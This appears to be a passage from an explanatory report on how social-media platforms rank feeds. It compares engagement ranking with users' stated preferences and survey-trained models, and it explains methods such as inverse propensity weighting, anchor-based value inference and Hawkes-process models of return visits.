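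### Choosing the tweets people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets she had most wanted to see of the roughly twenty she had rated. It contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's timeline. They had not registered this analysis in advance.

The reduction in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new timeline did not differ significantly from the algorithm's in how it made people feel about either side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a platform's feed calmer while making its readers more one-sided.

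Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Facebook, where engagement ranking favoured people's own racial or religious group more than their stated wishes did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly deliberate. If so, a designer cannot assume that reflection makes people more open to others, because people may be sure, even after reflection, that they do not want to hear from the other party.

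The result depends on which tweets were available. Each person had about eighteen distinct tweets, half of them selected for engagement, and these may have included few civil tweets from the other side. A real platform chooses from far more. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found about 1,700 candidate posts for each feed in X's published code from 2025.

The result also depends on how the researchers broke ties. An average score of about 0.5 means that people said "yes" to at least half of the tweets, or roughly nine out of eighteen, so for many people "yes" tweets alone would nearly fill or overfill the ten places. Milli and colleagues broke ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility, the timeline contained much less hostility and no longer showed people more from their own side. Stated preferences left many ranking choices open, so the designer could pursue another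 goal without overruling anyone. Later work, such as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment on three platforms, treats reducing hostility through ranking as an aim in itself.

### X's feed since 2023

These findings describe a version of Twitter's feed that no longer exists. Shortly after the study, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, while the August 2026 code predicts about sixty. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites reports that X was moving to an algorithm powered by Grok, its own family of language models, in October 2025, and that it began to rank the Following feed algorithmically a month later. Anyone who repeats the audit will have to check that the feed used as a baseline is still chronological.

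*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that only 20% of the posts in the default For You feed came from accounts the user followed. Comparing such a feed with the latest posts from followed accounts now mainly tests whether people prefer posts from strangers. To learn whether the algorithm picks the right posts from followed accounts, a researcher would have to compare those posts separately.

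Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on well-being. It also made their views on policy and current events more conservative. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on users' views.

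One reason may be that the algorithm changes whom people follow. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who switched to it followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers also found that, in chronological order, posts from conservative accounts would make up 9 percentage points more of the timeline for people who had used the algorithm than for the other group, an increase of 60%.

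A chronological timeline therefore partly reflects what the algorithm recommended earlier. Most of Milli and colleagues' participants had probably been using the algorithmic timeline, which was the default. If it had led them to follow angrier accounts, the audit underestimates how much anger the algorithm added. The experiment doesn't show that this happened, because it measured the accounts' politics, not their anger, and the people who switched were among the quarter of users who had earlier chosen the chronological feed.

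*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used AI agents in place of human users and found significantly more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts in X's For You feed than in the Following feed. Agents acting as left-leaning users saw over 22% more right-leaning content in For You, which is hard to explain as the feed giving people more of what they agree with. This suggests that the pattern of divisive content has continued past 2023. But AI agents have no wishes for the feed to satisfy, and Gauthier and colleagues did not ask their participants about individual posts, so neither study can show whether the earlier finding on stated preferences still holds.

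### Asking people to build a feed

Ratings of individual posts reveal little about how a person would put a feed together. Someone might want one joke among ten news stories without wanting ten jokes. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers re-ranked people's own Twitter feeds by a value that mattered to them, and participants could distinguish the result from the engagement-ranked feed more often than chance. This shows that ranking by such values can noticeably change a feed, though people can notice the change without preferring it.

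In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) began by surveying Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more.

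Twenty people went on to an hour-long interview. Each chose one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided eighteen-year-old and a young conservative) and arranged a feed for that user from fifteen real Facebook posts, discarding any that did not belong. They saw the same posts ranked by total engagement on Facebook only after they had finished.

Kim and colleagues compared the two feeds using rank-biased overlap. This measure calculates the share of posts that the feeds have in common in their top one, top two, top three, and so on, then averages those shares, giving more weight to the top of the feed. For example, if the engagement feed runs A, B, C, D and a participant's feed runs C, D, A, B, the shares are 0, 0, 2/3 and 1.

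| Posts compared | Engagement feed | Participant's feed | Share in common | Average share for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | A | C | 0 | 1/4 |
| Top 2 | A, B | C, D | 0 | 1/2 |
| Top 3 | A, B, C | C, D, A | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Top 4 | A, B, C, D | C, D, A, B | 1 | 1 |

If each row counts half as much as the one above, and identical feeds score 1, the participant's feed scores 0.16. A random order would score 0.43 on average, so the participant has tended to push the most engaging posts down. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that the feeds people built overlapped with the engagement feed significantly less than random feeds of similar length did.

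The finding is striking but rests on little evidence. The researchers compared all twenty feeds with a single ranking of fifteen posts, so a few lurid posts at the top of that ranking would be enough to produce the finding. The ranking was also the same for everyone, whereas a real platform would have predicted what each person engages with. The researchers wanted to study how people understand the gap between their engagement and their stated preferences, so they excluded people who had no such gap. The study therefore cannot show how common the gap is. Participants were mostly more satisfied with the feeds they had built, but this may be partly because people tend to like their own work.

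The feeds that participants built exposed the invented users to opposing views about as much as the engagement feed did, and Kim and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers. Milli and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, and they probably better predict what would happen if a platform asked its users what they wanted. Milli and colleagues' participants rated tweets from their own timelines, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants decided what somebody else should see, using a set of posts that the researchers had deliberately balanced. One of the latter put Fox News next to CNN so that the user would not be "constantly bombarded with one kind of content". People may sincerely recommend a balanced mix of news to an undecided eighteen-year-old without wanting one themselves.

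### How far to trust survey answers

Even a careful survey answer depends on the question. Suppose the nurse who watches videos late at night rates three posts from 1 to 5.

| Post | "Do you want to see more like this?" | "Was this worth your time?" | "Is this good for the world?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report on understaffed hospital wards | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| A friend's holiday photographs | 5 | 5 | 3 |
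| A joke about a politician she dislikes | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The report comes last on the first question because she has had enough of hospitals for one day, second on the second because she is glad to have read it, and first on the third because she thinks everyone else should read it. None of these answers is mistaken or insincere. A company that chooses one of the questions is deciding whether its feed should follow her tastes, her judgement of how she spent her time, or her opinion of what is good for other people, which is not really a preference about her own feed.

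"Good for the world" ratings nevertheless measure something that engagement doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis in which users rated the posts with the very highest reach "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often. They also report a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose this question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation, which let staff demote posts and cite users' opinions as the reason. A company that tries many wordings and keeps the one that supports its plans learns little about what users want.

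Small differences in wording matter. Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that asking people whether a post angers them often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger others. They also struggled to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar, and does not distinguish posts that were somewhat worth it from those that were very much worth it. YouTube once dealt with this by offering "not good" and four grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

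The method of asking can matter as much as the wording. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers built feeds from interviews in which people described what they wanted. Participants preferred these feeds 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. When other participants specified their wishes through a structured manual procedure, they preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only the second method, the researchers might have concluded that people have no clear wishes beyond what they already get.

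Kim and colleagues used invented users partly because people answer in ways that make them look good, and participants have less reason to do this when the feed isn't their own. Asking participants about other people has the same advantage, but in both cases the researcher gets an opinion about others and has to guess how it applies to the person answering.

Survey respondents usually don't have to give up one thing to choose another. Milli and colleagues' participants could say yes to every tweet, although a feed that shows more of one thing has to show less of another. Asking people to divide ten imaginary coins among types of post would force them to choose, and would show whether the nurse wants hospital reports instead of photographs or only in addition to them. But she still wouldn't have to spend the evening with the feed she chose.

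That matters most for aspirations. In *Algorithmic Mirror* (2025), fourteen people explored their own YouTube histories, which typically held 20,000 to 40,000 videos. One noticed how small a share went to the hobbies they wanted to pursue, and another was surprised at the time spent on "things I didn't really want to watch". These people may have been failing to do what they wanted, or they may equally have liked the idea of a hobby more than the hobby itself, in which case a feed full of woodworking lessons would serve them badly. The same doubt applies to the film renters who kept a documentary on the shelf for weeks. A platform could learn more by giving people the feed they asked for and, after they have used it for a month, asking whether they still want it.

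Because surveys reach so few users, it also matters who replies. A platform can choose at random whom to ask, which avoids the bias of click logs towards the heaviest users, but this only helps if those people answer. If 70% of those who saw a post thought it worth their time, and dissatisfied people are twice as likely to answer as satisfied ones, only about 54% of the answers will be favourable. Collecting more answers would not correct this error, and the platform could rank the post below a less popular one whose admirers are keener to reply.

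## Training a ranking system on survey answers

Few users answer surveys, but a platform has to rank items for everyone. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a question on about 0.5% of video views and gets a response less than 2% of the time, which is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Platforms therefore train a model on the answers they have to predict how any user would answer about any item, and factor its predictions into the ranking.

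Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper that describes how YouTube used a neural network to predict answers to its satisfaction surveys and ranked videos partly by those predictions. Facebook did the same with the question of whether a post was "worth your time". In a 15-day test in 2020, adding that prediction to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

A 2024 paper by Cunningham and colleagues is one of the few sources that compare companies. It describes a one-day workshop with 18 participants, from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, plus former employees of an eighth platform. The organisers drafted twenty propositions in advance, the participants spent eight hours revising them, and the paper lists any public evidence for each. Five of the seven platforms said they were already using surveys about individual items. Many of the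 claims rest on private data from platforms the paper does not name, so outsiders cannot check them.

### Choosing the question and the views to ask about

In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey model, or UTIS, which helps rank short videos on Facebook Reels. Every day Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks about a video the user has just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer from 1 to 5.

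*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper by other researchers at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), compared this question with two alternatives. The researchers collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries, then tested whether an answer helped predict if the user would come back the next day. Their baseline model already included the user's activity that day and over the previous 28 days.

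| Answer added to the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0% |
| How well the video matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| How likely the user was to return for more posts like it | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a significant difference, but it comes close to asking people to forecast their own engagement. The late-night user from the earlier example could truthfully answer "very likely" about videos that she decides every afternoon to give up. A company that picks its question by how well the answers predict return visits will tend to pick one that she would answer the same way as someone who is glad of every hour. The question about interests has a similar problem, since the videos that keep her up may match her interests perfectly.

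A platform can catch some bad survey questions before launch. Bakhshi and colleagues had eight people think aloud while answering, to check that they understood the question. Li and colleagues instead compared answers to their question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", with behaviour, and found that satisfied viewers also watched and interacted more than usual. Some agreement of this kind is reassuring, but if answers matched behaviour perfectly, the survey would add no information.

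The platform also has to decide which views to ask about. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that the answer reflects some experience of it. This leaves out videos that people reject at once. Suppose viewers swipe away 40% of videos within seconds and would be satisfied with 10% of those, compared with 80% of the rest. The true satisfaction rate is 52%, but the survey would give 80%. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by asking at random, whether or not the user had skipped the video, and showing a playable thumbnail as a reminder. A platform can detect the bias by checking whether skipped videos are much rarer among the views it asks about than among all views.

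Even a random sample of views covers only videos that the ranking system showed. If it never shows a user documentaries, the platform will collect no answers from her about them, and the model will have to predict her answers from other people's. A platform can reduce this problem by occasionally showing items that its ranking would have left out, though some of these will waste users' time.

### Correcting for people who do not answer

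People who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them. The usual correction, called inverse propensity weighting, is to estimate each person's chance of answering and weight their answer by one divided by that chance.

| Group | Chance of answering | Answers | Favourable answers | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 10% | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Occasional users | 2% | 20 | 8 | 50 |

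Without weights, 88 of the 120 answers are favourable, or 73%. With weights, the total is 80 × 10 + 8 × 50 = 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%, which is what the platform would have found if everyone had answered and the favourable share in each group had stayed the same. Weighting also makes the estimate less certain, because 20 people now account for half the total weight. The weighted average is about as uncertain as an average of 67 equally weighted answers.

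TikTok uses this method. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes one model that predicts who will submit an answer and a second that predicts the answer, trained with weights based on the first model's predictions. The paper measures the second model by the chance that it scores a video with a given complaint above one without it; random guessing would score 50%. For the survey that asks whether users liked a video, weighting raised this figure from 74.2% to 76.6%. Among the quarter least likely to respond, it rose from 71% to 85.5%. These figures could be calculated only for people who did respond, so they are weak evidence about users who never answer.

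Weighting also fails when people's opinion of the video affects whether they answer. In the earlier example, the post's critics were keener to reply. If all its viewers look alike in the platform's records, they get the same weight and the share of favourable answers stays too low. Bakhshi and colleagues checked that, after weighting, the people who answered closely resembled the rest in age, region, activity and time on the platform. This check can reveal a failed correction, but it can't rule out differences that the platform hasn't recorded.

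Some people tap an answer at random to dismiss the survey. Yu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. A platform could estimate how often this happens by asking some users about the same video twice and checking how often their answers agree.

### Predicting the answer for everyone else

Meta reduces the five-point answers to two categories, match or no match, to make them less noisy and easier to model. It then trains a small model on top of its main ranking model to predict the probability that a user would say a video matches her interests. The small model's inputs are the main model's predictions, such as how likely the user is to like or share the video, and information about the user and the content.

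The model can be small because the main one has already learned from a huge number of actions. A few thousand answers a day are too few to teach a system what every user likes, but they can teach it how predicted behaviour translates into answers. It might learn that a long predicted watch time is a good sign for cookery videos and a poor one for celebrity gossip. However, if two videos have similar features and the main model predicts the same behaviour for both, they will get nearly the same score even if the user would rate them differently. This is the same problem as the empty bowl of chips and the empty bowl of salad, unless information about the content lets the model tell the videos apart.

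Simplifying the answers loses information too. Bakhshi and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as positive and 1 and 2 as negative, and discarded every 3 because including them made the model worse at separating the two groups. But a feed contains plenty of videos that users would rate 3, and the model has to score them without having been trained on any.

Another difficulty is that when a company trains one model on both answers and behaviour, the behaviour can outweigh the answers. The model's predictions of survey answers then just follow watch time. Li and colleagues address this by giving the answers their own small set of parameters, which training on behaviour cannot change. The main model can use what these parameters have learned, and further training nudges its ranking towards the order that the answers support. Removing the separate parameters reduced performance more than removing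 any other part of the system.

Social Media Today reports that Meta's alignment with users' true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%, while PPC Land (2026) reports a rise from 48.3% to 63.2% and gives 71.5% as a separate figure. Meta's own post shows that the figures come from different measures, each comparing an older rule for guessing interests with the new model.

| Measure | What it means | Old rule | UTIS |
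|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the videos predicted to match, the share that users said matched | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Of the videos that users said matched, the share predicted to match | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | Of all the videos tested, the share predicted correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

So the rise from 48.3% to 63.2% is in precision. "More than 70%" appears to be the new accuracy, which should be compared with 59.5%. All the figures come from offline tests of how well the model predicts answers, and they don't measure the share of videos in people's feeds that match their interests.

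The three measures reported for the old rule and UTIS are consistent only if about 39% of the test videos were matches. A model that predicted "no match" for every video would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, more often than the old rule. UTIS is right about ten percentage points more often than that model, but more than a third of the videos it predicts will match do not.

### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

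One platform at the workshop reported that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The predictions therefore account for about 4% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation).

For a single item, the model predicts the user's answer only slightly better than chance. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, and the model scores one of two random items higher, the user will rate that item higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the item were picked by coin toss.

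A feed makes many such choices, so small advantages add up. Suppose the platform picks items from the 10% of candidates with the highest predicted ratings. On average, users will rate these items 0.35 standard deviations higher than random candidates, or about a third of a point if the standard deviation is one point on a five-point scale. The next table shows the chance that a set of items chosen this way will have a higher average rating than a random set of the same size.

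| Items in each set | Chance that the chosen set rates higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 99% |

A model that can barely predict whether a user will like the next video can thus reliably improve a week of videos. But this works only if its errors are independent and so cancel out. If the model overrates every angry political post, showing a hundred of them will not correct the mistake. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model performed differently on different kinds of content, such as cats and politics, so shared errors are likely.

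The correlation may also come from differences between people. Suppose half of all users rate everything 5 and the other half rate everything 3. A model that only recognised which half a user belonged to would predict every answer correctly but would not help rank anyone's feed. Ranking depends on differences between items for the same person, and surveys measure those poorly because hardly anyone answers about several videos. Because of this problem, Yu and colleagues tested whether their model could pick out the videos each user had liked, shared, disliked or reported. This test compares items for the same person, but it judges a survey model partly by engagement, which the survey was supposed to correct.

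### Adding the prediction to the ranking formula

Meta uses UTIS at two points. In the final ranking, its prediction is an input to the value function, which modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and moves down those with low predicted interest. Earlier, when gathering candidates, the system uses the predictions to revise each user's interest profile and to train the models that fetch videos. This earlier stage matters because the final ranking can only reorder what the system has already fetched, so if all the candidates are generic popular clips, even a good survey model can only choose the best of them.

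The survey prediction's effect on the final ranking depends on its weight. In the earlier example with X's weights, a friend's holiday photographs scored 0.107 and a columnist's jibe scored 0.140. Suppose a survey model gives the photographs a 0.7 chance of a favourable answer and the jibe 0.5. With a weight of 0.1 on this prediction, the jibe still comes first, by 0.190 to 0.177. With a weight of 1, the photographs come first, by 0.807 to 0.640, and the order changes at a weight of about 0.17.

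A less informative model should make less confident predictions. If it predicted 0.62 and 0.58 for the two posts, the weight would have to reach about 0.84 to change the order. A team that adds a survey prediction and sees no change in users' answers may therefore have set the weight too low, even if the survey is sound.

Bakhshi and colleagues act only on confident predictions. They boost a video if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, where 80% of positive predictions are correct. They demote it if the chance is below 0.38, where 60% of negative predictions are correct, and leave the rest alone. This limits the damage from errors, but at the lower threshold users would have wanted more of four in ten of the demoted videos.

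There is no agreed way to find the best weight. According to Cunningham and colleagues, testing weights properly takes many large, long experiments, so a platform can try only a few combinations. Estimating weights from past data is more precise but unreliable, because users who see highly rated posts differ from other users in ways the data do not record.

A team also has to decide what the weight should maximise, and better statistics would not settle that. Meta calls user retention a "tier 0" metric and presents improvements in it as the sign that UTIS succeeded. If a team raises the weight only while retention keeps rising, users' answers will count only to the extent that following them brings people back. A designer who wanted to serve users' considered preferences might raise the weight further and accept some lost visits.

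The companies all report good results from their online tests.

| System | Test | Survey answers | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTIS (Meta) | More than 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Likelihood of returning (Bakhshi and colleagues) | 14 days | Not reported | Sessions per user +0.030%, "not interested" −2.6% |
| Kuaishou, two settings (Li and colleagues) | 7 days | Satisfied +0.9% and +0.5% | Time in the app +0.40% and +0.34% |
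| TikTok (Yu and colleagues) | After launch | "Inappropriate" −2.06% | Dislikes −2.57%, reports −1.75% |

These companies are judging their own systems, and they have good reason to publish the versions that raised both satisfaction and use. Meta doesn't say how much retention improved. Bakhshi and colleagues report an improvement of one extra session in about 3,300, with a margin of error nearly as large, and note that a 14-day test cannot establish longer-term value. The workshop participants knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention, and these newer results only begin to provide it.

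A rise in high ratings is also less impressive when the model was trained to predict those same ratings. It shows that the system achieves its target, but not that the target is right. To check the target, a platform could ask a separate random group a question the model wasn't trained on, such as whether last night's session was worth the time. Without such a check, the 5.2% rise in engagement on Reels is hard to interpret. People may be watching more because the videos suit them better, or because the late-night user now finds the feed even harder to close.

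### Checking for drift

A survey model goes out of date as users, content and the product change. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, give an example from Twitter. Once videos began to play automatically, watching one was presumably weaker evidence that the user wanted to see it. A model trained to treat watching as a good sign would then have overestimated how much people liked videos.

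This kind of drift appears as a growing gap between predictions and new answers. Yu and colleagues measure the gap by dividing the average prediction by the actual rate and subtracting 1. If the model predicts that 60% of answers will be favourable and only 50% are, the result is 0.2, which means the model overestimates by a fifth. Platforms should calculate this separately for different kinds of content and users, because a model that is ten points too high on politics and ten points too low on cats can look accurate on average.

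The check requires a platform to keep surveying random users after the model is in place. Li and colleagues go further and update Kuaishou's model continuously as answers arrive. This keeps the model current, but with so few answers, frequent updates can make it follow chance fluctuations. If predictions swing from day to day while the average answer stays the same, the updates are probably too large or too frequent.

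### Inferring value from one trustworthy signal

Milli and colleagues propose a method that needs no survey. They treat whether a user values an item as a hidden yes-or-no variable that affects everything she does with the item. The designer picks one behaviour whose meaning is clear, called the anchor, and uses it to work out how strongly every other behaviour indicates value. The resulting probability that the user values the item can replace the usual weighted sum.

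They applied this to millions of Twitter users' responses to notifications about tweets, such as a message that several friends had liked something. Their anchor was the option "See less often", because they assumed that nobody who chooses it values the notification. Favouriting a tweet would be a less reliable anchor on the positive side because, as they point out, people also do it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation.

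The method makes three assumptions about the anchor, which here is the user choosing "See less often". The first is that whether she values the notification affects her chance of choosing "See less often", whatever else she has done. The second is that no other behaviour depends on the anchor, which is reasonable if choosing it is normally the last thing she does. The third is that once she has chosen it, her earlier actions give no further information about whether she values the notification. This follows on Twitter if the anchor always means that she did not value it.

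The designer must also supply some numbers. Milli and colleagues assumed that users value half of all notifications. To estimate how value affects clicking, they compared notifications sent at random with those chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose people click 7% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones. Under these assumptions, they click 7% of the notifications they don't value and 13% of those they do, so a clicked notification has a 65% chance of being valued.

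The anchor extends this to other behaviour. Of 10,000 clicked notifications, users did not value 3,500. Suppose they chose "See less often" for 140. Since users choose this only for notifications they did not value, each use represents 25 unvalued notifications. If users replied to 1,000 of the 10,000 and chose "See less often" for 4 of those, about 100 of the 1,000 were unvalued, so a notification that gets a reply has about a 90% chance of being valued.

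This calculation gives the wrong result if the model doesn't account for users often clicking or opening a notification to find out what it is before they reject it. This habit produces a high rate of "See less often" among clicked notifications, so a model that leaves it out will treat clicking as a sign of dislike. The next table gives the probabilities of value that Milli and colleagues obtained with and without this link.

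| Behaviour | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking in the notifications tab | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opening from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Following a link in the tweet | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Without the link, most behaviours lowered the estimated value below the starting point of 0.5, which alerted the researchers to the mistake. A simpler model, which treated behaviours as unrelated once value was known, did even worse, producing mostly negative probabilities.

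The full model can also learn how behaviours combine. A long stay in the app implied a 0.91 chance of value if the user had opened the notification from the home screen, but only 0.64 if they had clicked it in the notifications tab, where they were already in the app. A weighted sum that gives time in the app a single weight cannot make this distinction.

The method's result is sensitive to the assumed numbers. In the example, if users had valued a fifth of the random notifications instead of none, the same click rates would imply a 75% chance of value, not 65%. The comparison also assumes that the algorithm's choices attract more clicks only because people value them more. Milli and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get them for other reasons. The method would then count the algorithm's success at attracting clicks as evidence of value, which again assumes that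 clicks reveal what users prefer.

The figure for replies shows a further limit. The model treats a reply as strong evidence of value, but X's former head of product later blamed predicted replies for ragebait. The difference may be between notifications in 2020 and the feed in 2026. A more general explanation is that people who cannot resist answering angry posts may seldom ask to see fewer of them. Similarly, the late-night user may never reject the videos that keep her awake. An anchor based on rejection will probably miss what people regret but keep choosing.

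Milli and colleagues judged their results by whether the probabilities looked sensible, with retweets ranking above replies and replies above clicks. They chose not to report engagement because their measure is meant to differ from it, so engagement cannot test whether the measure works. They suggest checking whether the measure predicts users' answers about what they value. A platform that surveys random users could do this with its existing data, by looking for items that the anchor method scores highly but users say were not worth their time.

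## Ranking by return visits, quality and approval across groups

A platform can also look for better targets in the records it already has, such as whether people return. In the session model of Kleinberg and colleagues, system 2 decides whether to open the app, and temptation acts only once a session has started, which is plausible as a rough description. The late-night user has the next video in front of her at midnight, but at breakfast the screen is off and she can remember how tired she was yesterday. Two other targets rate the item itself. Quality scores try to measure how good an item is regardless of who sees it, and approval across groups favours items that people on opposing sides both like. None of these targets requires the platform to survey each user.

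### Telling impulsive returns from lasting ones

People also open apps on impulse, for instance after seeing a notification. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) therefore propose looking at when people return as well as how often. They assume that a merely tempting session makes another visit more likely for a short while, and a beneficial one for much longer. A platform could then use the content of each session and the timing of later ones to work out which content has the lasting effect.

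Their method uses a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a time, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. A user's rate of visits at time t is

rate(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

The sum runs over her earlier visits, and s is the time since each one. μ is the rate at which she would visit regardless of what she had seen before. On average, each session triggers α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through lasting benefit. β₁ and β₂ set how fast these two effects fade, and β₁ is larger.

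The values of α₁ and α₂ depend on what the user saw. The system represents each item as a list of numbers describing its features, and each user as two such lists, one for what tempts her and one for what benefits her. The better the session's content matches a list, the higher the corresponding α. Agarwal and colleagues cap each α at 0.5, because if one visit triggered more than one further visit on average, use would grow without limit.

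The α values in the following example are invented. Time is in days, and β₁ and β₂ are 4 and 1, as in most of the paper's simulations. The table counts only visits a session triggers directly.

| Session | First 6 hours | Rest of the first day | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) | 0.275 | 0.181 | 0.044 | 0.5 |
| Science videos (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) | 0.152 | 0.199 | 0.149 | 0.5 |

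A platform that only counted return visits would rate the two sessions equally, but the science videos trigger more than three times as many visits after the first day. The method uses this difference by searching for the values that make the recorded visit times most probable. It then ranks items by how well they match the user's second list, the one for benefit.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data this recovers the true values if the two effects fade at different speeds, the sessions are varied enough to cover every feature, and what the user sees does not depend on when she visited before. Real platforms would struggle to meet the last condition, since their recommenders keep learning from recent visits. If a platform saves its most tempting videos for people who have been away for a week, it can no longer assume that the content explains the timing of visits and not the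 reverse.

The researchers tested the method only on simulated users whose visits followed the model exactly. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the estimates of what tempted and what benefited the user were badly wrong, but they improved sharply as the speeds moved apart. In another simulation, ranking by estimated benefit gave users the highest utility possible, while ranking by temptation and benefit combined gave them about half of that once the two conflicted even slightly.

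It also needs a lot of data. To study the effect of the fading speeds, the researchers simulated 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The paper suggests pooling data from people who behave alike, and a real platform would have to do this.

Even a platform with perfect estimates would have to decide what to maximise. In the model, a user's long-run rate of visits is μ/(1 − α₁ − α₂). The next table sets μ at 0.3 visits a day and, like the paper, measures utility per visit by α₂.

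| Content | α₁ | α₂ | Visits per day | Utility per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most beneficial | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Most tempting | 0.50 | 0.32 | 1.67 | 0.53 |

The first kind of content gives the most utility per visit, the second the most per day, and the third the most visits. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise its daily active users simply by making sessions tempting enough to keep people coming back. They also point out that content that is both tempting and useful may do more good in total than the most useful content, because people see it more often. But this comparison treats every visit as a gain and ignores what the user would otherwise have done. If each visit also took time worth more than 0.3 to the user, the most useful content would give the most utility both per visit and per day.

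The 2022 paper *Learning to Suggest Breaks* gives another reason why longer use can conflict with return visits. In its model, a user engages more often when the utility of what she consumes exceeds a natural rate of decay, and less often otherwise. With this rule alone, use of a good recommender would grow forever, so the paper adds a quantity called interest, which extended consumption depletes. A platform optimising only for return visits might therefore still want people to stop before their interest ran out.

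### Habit, notifications and missing alternatives

The data can show that one effect fades slowly, but treating that effect as a benefit is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Habit is the clearest counterexample. In *Digital Addiction*, people who had been paid to cut back on apps still used them less several weeks after the payments stopped, so the effect of use on later use can also fade slowly. The method would count this habit as a lasting benefit. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, yet the people it affects are among those a better target should help most.

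The opposite error is possible too. Someone who learns to fix a tap from one good tutorial has no reason to come back until something else breaks, while a drawn-out series brings her back every evening. Ranking by return visits would place the series above the tutorial, as ranking by session length would.

Notifications prompt some return visits. If a platform sends one the morning after every long session, the timing of returns partly reflects the platform's schedule. The platform could exclude visits that begin with a tap on a notification, but a person may see the notification and open the app an hour later. It would be safer to turn notifications off for a random group of users and check whether the same content still brings them back.

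A shortage of alternatives distorts a simple count of visits more than the Hawkes process. If the nurse's ward arranges its shifts in the app, she will open it whatever the feed contains. In a count of return visits, these visits count in the feed's favour, whereas in the Hawkes process they should count towards μ. But neither measure can show that the product is good in itself. The students who wished TikTok did not exist kept using it because being the only one to stay away was worse. A considered decision to return shows at most that a visit is better than the available alternatives, so a company's retention can rise because a rival has closed.

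Agarwal and colleagues cite two earlier studies that report a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention. They expect their method to point in the right direction on average, even if the model is only roughly correct. That is a reasonable hope for a whole population, but less reassuring for heavy users, whose habits are probably strongest and who supply most of the data.

### Scoring items for quality

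An item's quality score is the same for every viewer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms get these scores from paid raters, models trained on raters' labels, or fixed rules. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used raters' judgements of whether posts inform, connect or entertain. It has also used facts about the website a post links to, such as its search traffic and how central it is in the web's network of links.

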